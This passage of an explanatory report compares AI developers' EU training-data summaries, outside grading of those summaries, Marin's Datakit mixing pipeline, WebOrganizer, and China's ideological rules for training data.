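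These gaps follow from the law's purpose. As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, the summary required by the Act is meant to help people enforce their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Someone whose writing was deleted by a filter has no obvious right to enforce, since the company didn't train on that writing.

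The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both companies trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
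| Main websites crawled | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | Types of site, such as mathematics sites, and endings such as .com and .org |
| Removal of illegal content | May include keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
| Other information on data processing | None | None |

Neither company names any website it crawled. OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. Either it included pages from someone else's older crawl or the start date means something else, and OpenAI doesn't explain which in the summary.

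Developers have still disclosed some new information through the form. Anthropic reports in its summary that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts", a source missing from the paragraph in its Fable 5.1 card. In its own summary, OpenAI lists three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as generators of synthetic training text, and states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra from scratch, the model should be at little risk of picking up the hidden traits that Cloud and colleagues found in generated data.

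### Grading the summaries

Companies were slow to comply. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), an opinion piece from Open Future, complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models without meaningful summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five across all providers.

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now grades the summaries. The grading method has 242 questions, including 46 about crawled data and 17 about data processing. The transparency grade reflects whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80 summaries, up from 39 in early August, and gives grades for 64 of them. The table shows a selection.

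| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small European developers. The grades rate the summaries rather than the data, so a developer could earn an A+ for an honest description of a very poor dataset. They also depend on which questions are on the form. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* evaluation gives Google's summary for that model 90 out of 100 for transparency on data processing but only about 60 overall. Google seems to have found the filtering questions easy to answer because the form has so few of them.

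The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists the most common faults in the summaries. None of the providers had named the specific websites they crawled, even though the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its crawls they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material. The summaries were also hard to find, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

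The lab lists 46 more models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the duty took effect. The list is preliminary, and some gaps may be legitimate because a developer can cover related models with one document. Google (2026) uses a single summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including several Flash models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Combined summaries save paperwork, but the lab objects that they make it hard to tell which data went into which model.

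Companies that don't comply risk fines, and the AI Office is investigating, according to a Euractiv report that the lab cites. Enforcement may already have had some effect. In early August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but it has since found others from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

In another independent measure, Stanford University asks developers for details that the EU form leaves out. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no credit on a question about the five largest sources of data from its own products and services.

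### Marin's Datakit

Open developers can show exactly what they did to their data, and some of them now delete much less of it. Marin's pipeline, Datakit, starts with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. According to Held, removing duplicates cuts 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens. Deleting every document that shares a run of 13 words with a test used to evaluate models cuts another 13.66 billion tokens. About 23.1 trillion tokens, or 92%, remain, whereas DCLM's pipeline kept 1.6% of its pool.

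That comparison makes Datakit look better than it should, because other developers had already filtered much of its text. Most of the text comes from a few large collections by Nvidia, Hugging Face, the nonprofit institute Ai2 and a European language project, which drew on archives such as Common Crawl. Pages that those developers deleted are still missing from Datakit.

Datakit then sorts the remaining documents. One model groups them by content into 40 topics, without human labels. Another scores their quality and puts each document in one of five bands. The cut-offs between bands are different for code, prose and mathematics, so that code isn't scored lower for not reading like prose. This gives the 200 groups that the Marin team mixed in different proportions in its roughly 1,000 small training runs. From the results, the team fitted a regression, a formula that predicts test scores from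 the mixture's proportions, and used it to choose the proportions for the large model.

A filter decides whether the model will see a page at all, while Datakit's proportions determine how often. If a group contains *n* tokens and makes up a share *w* of a training run of *N* tokens, the model sees each of its tokens on average

*wN* / *n*

times. A filter is the special case in which this number is zero for the rejected groups and the same for all the others.

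Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of high-quality text, 3 trillion of middling text and 6 trillion of poor text, and wants to train on 6 trillion tokens. The developer could filter out the poor text and use the other 4 trillion tokens one and a half times. Or it might use a weighted mixture, with 50% of the training text from the best group, 35% from the middle and 15% from the worst.

| Quality | Tokens available | Times seen with the filter | Times seen with the weights |
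|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 trillion | 1.5 | 3 |
| Middling | 3 trillion | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Poor | 6 trillion | 0 | 0.15 |

The model now trains on the best text twice as often. This is probably safe, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text up to about four times does little harm. A poor page still has about a one in seven chance of appearing, so if the quality scorer has scored a whole class of pages too low, the model will learn something from them. The developer can also change the sampling weights later without reprocessing the whole collection.

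Weights help with false positives, but a very low weight has nearly the same effect as deletion. If the scorer puts most pages in a dialect into the bottom band, the model will rarely train on them, and a regression that predicts test scores isn't designed to correct this. The proportions that work best in Marin's small runs may also be wrong for a large model. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models tolerate junk better and gain more from the useful text mixed in with it, so the best weight for a low-quality group may rise with model size.

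Datakit's deduplication carries a similar risk. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls, what remained of an older crawl was mostly junk. Datakit also removes duplicates across its entire collection, so it depends on its scorer to put such junk in a low band, where it gets a small weight.

Marin keeps records close to what Bender and colleagues asked for, at the level of datasets. Its catalogue records each dataset's source and, as far as possible, its version, and a public page lists licences and token counts. The team accepts only datasets with broadly permissive licences or explicit permission to train models.

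Marin doesn't publish its own copies of other people's data. Anyone who wants to rebuild the collection has to download each dataset from its original source, so the new copy won't include anything the owner has removed. For instance, Hugging Face regularly updates a large collection of code to honour programmers' requests to opt out. Held acknowledges that nobody can therefore reproduce the full collection exactly. The critics wanted both good records and respect for the people who wrote the data, but these aims conflict here.

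### Topics and formats

*Organize the Web* (2025) helps explain why adjusting the proportions of different kinds of pages can achieve much of what a filter does. It describes WebOrganizer, a tool hosted by Ai2 that sorts web pages by topic and by format, such as news article or tutorial. The researchers worked out what mixture of topics and formats a quality filter selects, then used that mixture without having the filter judge individual pages.

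The mixture of subjects and kinds of page alone produced up to 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's improvement. The filter therefore seems to work mostly by selecting certain subjects and kinds of page, rather than by selecting for quality. For DCLM's classifier, the mixture alone did considerably worse than the filter, so that classifier must also detect something else.

If a filter mostly selects text by subject, a developer might as well choose the subjects openly. Anyone can understand and dispute a decision to take 10% of the training text from health pages, but few people could work out that share from a classifier's parameters.

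WebOrganizer's developers also published a collection of 200 billion tokens in which each document has a quality score, topic and format from *Organize the Web*. An auditor can pick any quality cut-off and see which documents it would delete, but not which ones were already deleted when the developers applied RefinedWeb's rules and removed duplicates. The collection is tiny compared with Datakit, but it is more useful for studying who loses out from filtering.

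### Political content in China's rules

China regulates the content of training data directly. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources and to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They also require the services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, made these requirements more specific. Developers had to assess each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of its content was "illegal or unhealthy". In Chinese law, that category includes pornography, incitement to ethnic hatred, and material that harms the nation's honour or interests.

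The standard also called for people to check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. With a sample of that size, they can estimate the share of unacceptable items to within about 0.6 percentage points. The procedure is similar in form to what Western critics of filtering recommend, since developers assess sources first and people read some of the text. But the sample comes only from text that a developer intends to keep, so checking it can't reveal what the filters removed by mistake. Accurate reporting could also count as unacceptable if the government finds the subject embarrassing.

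The state also supports collections of approved text. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September 2026 announcement of one of these, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. The corpus is meant to address a real shortage of Chinese text, since Common Crawl contains far less Chinese than English. Cowhig has not measured the collection's contents but presumes that it adds books, magazine articles and government documents, and says that ideologically suspect material may be filtered out in the process. Jo and Gebru had warned that selecting sources gives curators power over what a collection contains, and a government that selects text for a whole industry has a great deal of that power.

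### How far developers have met the critics' requests

The critics' most basic request was that developers not train on a raw crawl, and every developer described above filters its data or starts from filtered data. Another request came from the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a summary of Baack's findings, which suggested that Common Crawl could require developers to disclose that they had used its archive. Common Crawl hasn't had to require this of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the EU form made them disclose it.

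Developers have partly met the request for documentation. Marin and the best-graded European projects document their datasets well, but not individual pages. The large companies describe types of source. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The EU accepts some of this reasoning, since the Commission designed its template to balance trade secrets against the public's interest. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold a list of biological terms, but a weak reason to withhold the names of the most heavily crawled websites.

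Hugging Face, Ai2 and Nvidia now supply filtered text to many other developers, so they partly fill the role of the dedicated filtering bodies that Baack proposed. They publish their methods, but outsiders have no formal say in what they delete.

Large developers have mostly declined to replace general web crawls with chosen sources, usually because those sources contain too little text. Held puts the training data of recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, far more than the Common Pile can supply. OpenAI and Anthropic do add licensed and private data, and OpenAI pays experienced professionals to create examples of office work, but these additions are meant to improve the model's skills. Where text in a language or field is scarce, OpenAI reports using AI models to generate more of it, whereas Bender and colleagues wanted developers to seek out the people missing from the data.

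In their disclosures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't report how much harmless text their filters delete or who wrote it. They don't explain the omission, and the EU template has no question about it. The AI Accountability Lab expects the AI Office to revise the template over time. The office could easily add a question about the share of text that each filter removes in each language, and a developer that keeps ordinary records of its pipeline should already have the answer.
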